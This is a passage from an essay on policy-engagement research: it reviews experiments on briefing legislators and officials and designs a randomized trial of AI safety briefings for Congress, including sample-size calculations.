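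One trial tested longer-term help for congressional offices. Staff of the Research-to-Policy Collaboration find out what evidence offices need, prepare a network of researchers to respond quickly, and help the two sides keep working together, as Green, Crowley and Scott describe in *Federal use of research evidence*. In a pilot, ten offices made 79 requests for evidence about children and young people, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. For the full trial, the team randomly assigned both researchers and offices. Max Crowley and colleagues reported in 2021 that staff in the assisted offices valued research more as a way to understand issues, and that the bills those offices introduced made more use of it.

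The programme involved the right institution, and its help resembles what an AI safety group could offer. But a bill that cites plenty of research can still be bad or fail to advance, and the people who ran the programme also evaluated it.

Group discussions may have a different benefit from private briefings. In another of Zelizer's experiments, they appeared to reduce the partisan divide among a bill's supporters. There is little other controlled evidence in favour of roundtables.

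### Adopted policy

Hjort and colleagues also studied what mayors did after hearing about research. They randomly invited about half of 1,818 Brazilian mayors who were coming to a convention to a 45-minute session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9 per cent came. Between 15 and 24 months later, the team asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors had not been invited, 32 per cent were sending them. Attending the session raised that share by 10 percentage points, but the average gain across everyone invited was only about 4 points because most did not attend.

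The session had no effect on another common tax policy, which is evidence against the idea that it worked by reminding mayors about tax collection in general. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a simple recommendation without any evidence might have worked equally well. A reminder letter is also among the easiest policies to adopt, since it is cheap and a mayor can largely decide on it alone.

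Governments often ignore good evidence, even from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 American cities had run with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes to things like the letters a city sends. The cities adopted the tested change in 27 per cent of cases, and the strength of the evidence hardly predicted which changes they adopted. *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024) notes that cities adopted 25 per cent of the changes whose trial results pointed in the wrong direction.

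The best predictor of adoption was whether the trial had changed a letter the city already sent or introduced a new one. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this to inertia. Changes to an existing letter become part of the department's yearly routine, but somebody has to remember to send a new letter. Cost doesn't seem to be the reason, because they found the same pattern with electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected the evidence to matter more.

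Cities were not randomly assigned strong or weak results, so this is weaker evidence about causes than the Brazilian experiment. The pattern can still help someone decide what to propose. A clause that expands the Commerce Department's existing testing may be more likely to be carried out than one that needs a new agency.

### How far this carries over to a frontier-model law

| Experiment | Outcome measured | Relevance to a contested federal law |
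|---|---|---|
| Emails about AI to state legislators | Attention | The right subject, but opening a link commits nobody to anything |
| Donors asking for meetings with House offices | Attention, in the form of access | High for who gets a senior meeting, none for what follows |
| Danish councillors reading figures | Belief | Greater the more partisan AI becomes |
| Brazilian officials reading studies | Belief | Limited, because no party leader was telling them what to think |
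| Briefings on veterans' bills | Public position | The closest to a real briefing, but on bills with few opponents |
| New Mexico district polls | Public position, in the form of votes | Useful for showing members that voters care, if they do |
| Researchers helping congressional offices | Belief, and the content of bills | The right institution, but on family policy |
| Brazilian mayors and tax letters | Adopted policy | Low, because one mayor can do what in Washington takes two chambers and a president |
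| American cities and their own trials | Adopted policy | A warning about what happens after the evidence is in |

If Zelizer's 5-point gain held for a frontier-model bill, briefing all 435 House members would add about 22 cosponsors. A sponsor would be delighted with that, but most of the 22 would probably have voted for the bill anyway. More signatures also probably wouldn't have got the FRONTIER Act a hearing in 2026 or changed the president's mind.

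### A trial of AI safety briefings

An AI safety group could get better evidence by running its own trial in the new Congress. It would ask offices in both chambers whether they would accept a half-hour briefing on independent evaluation, until 240 agreed. It would sort these offices by party, chamber and committee, then randomly choose half of each set to be briefed in the first three weeks. The other 120 would get the same briefing after week ten. In Zelizer's experiment, one briefer covered 76 legislators in three weeks, so two teams could brief 120 offices in that time.

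If researchers hold the lottery after offices agree, few of the chosen offices should drop out, and both groups will consist of offices willing to listen. But the result would not show how a briefing would affect offices that refuse.

| When | What the group records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Before the lottery | A short quiz for the aide who covers AI, and the member's past statements | Starting point |
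| Weeks 1 to 3 | Who comes to the briefing, how senior they are, and whether they ask for more | Attention |
| Week 8 | The quiz again, and whether the aide thinks the White House accord makes a law unnecessary | Belief |
| Week 10 | Cosponsorships and public statements | Public position |
| One year | Whether the office has proposed wording on evaluation | Content of bills |

Someone other than the briefers should give the quiz and mark it without knowing which offices have had a briefing. The quiz should test facts, such as how many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, because aides can easily guess which opinions a safety group wants to hear. The group could use some existing measures. *Tools for measuring federal lawmakers’ use of research evidence*, by Long, Green and colleagues, describes a survey that 80 congressional staff have already taken and a way to code bills for their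 use of research. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, which reports a trial that sent state legislative offices up to 75 research emails, took its outcome data from a commercial database.

The number of offices needed depends on the size of the effect the group hopes to detect:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n is the number of offices in each group, p₁ is the share that would pass the quiz or cosponsor the bill without a briefing, and p₂ is the share that would do so with one. The 7.85 reflects the usual standards of an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of finding one that isn't there.

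| Effect to detect | Without briefing | With briefing | Offices per group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More aides pass the quiz | 40% | 60% | 95 | 190 |
| More members cosponsor, as in Zelizer's experiment | 8.1% | 13.5% | 515 | 1,030 |
| The same, if only half the offices chosen for a briefing take it | 8.1% | 10.8% | 1,840 | 3,680 |

A trial with 240 offices would be large enough to measure the effect on quiz scores if 80 per cent of aides answered, which would give 96 in each group. It would be too small to measure the likely effect on cosponsorship, because with 120 offices per group it could reliably detect only a rise from 8 per cent to about 21 per cent. Finding no difference in cosponsorship would therefore be only weak evidence that briefings have no effect on it, and the organisers should say so before the trial starts.

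Congress has only 535 voting members, so no trial there can reach 1,030 offices. Zelizer dealt with having few legislators by using 16 bills, which gave 1,216 pairs of legislators and bills from only 76 legislators. This would be harder with AI because the bills overlap. An aide who learns about the Hugging Face attack in a briefing on the FRONTIER Act will also think differently about the AI Kill Switch Act. About seven state legislatures of average size would have enough members between them, but each would need a similar bill, and only a handful of states introduced frontier-model bills in 2026.

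Offices also talk to one another. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position, expect others to follow*, argues that changing one legislator's mind can change others'. Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026) describes a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", where state lawmakers share the wording of AI bills and compare notes on industry lobbying. If briefed offices pass on what they learned, offices still waiting for a briefing will improve too, and comparing the two groups will understate the effect of the briefings.

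The group could reduce this problem by assigning whole clusters of offices that work closely together, but it would then need more offices. With clusters of five and a correlation of 0.1 between the results of offices in the same cluster, it would need 266 offices to answer the quiz, 1.4 times as many as without clustering. At an 80 per cent response rate, it would have to recruit about 330 offices, well over half of Congress.

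### Testing briefings during a policy window

Policy windows make this much harder. *Strategies for effective dissemination of research to United States policymakers* contrasts academic research, which typically takes years, with the weeks or months a policymaker may have to champion a measure. An office waiting until week ten would have missed the September 2026 window. Understandably, few advocates who believe a window is open will tell half of Congress to wait.

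They will be even less willing to let chance decide whether the most powerful people get a briefing. In one of the college experiments, the lobbyist insisted on contacting certain party leaders, so the researchers had to leave them out. An AI trial would probably have to leave out the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee for the same reason, even though the chair's reaction matters most. If a big AI news story broke during the trial, both groups would see it, so the comparison would still be fair, but the result would show only what a briefing adds in a week when everybody is already talking about AI.

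One solution is to brief everyone in random order. Williamson's *Supporting Policy In Health with Research* describes a trial with a similar staggered design in six Australian health agencies. The design suits a policy window because no group can brief every office on the first day. At eight meetings a day, 120 offices take three weeks. If the group draws the order in advance and has the quiz ready, it can start the morning after an incident. Halfway through, it can compare the 60 offices it has briefed with the 60 it hasn't, and no office will have waited longer than it would have without a trial. If every aide replied, the group could detect a rise in the quiz pass rate from 40 per cent to about 65.

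Scheduled windows are easier to prepare for. The New Mexico researchers could get their survey ready because they knew a special session was coming, and an AI safety group could do the same for the annual defence bill.
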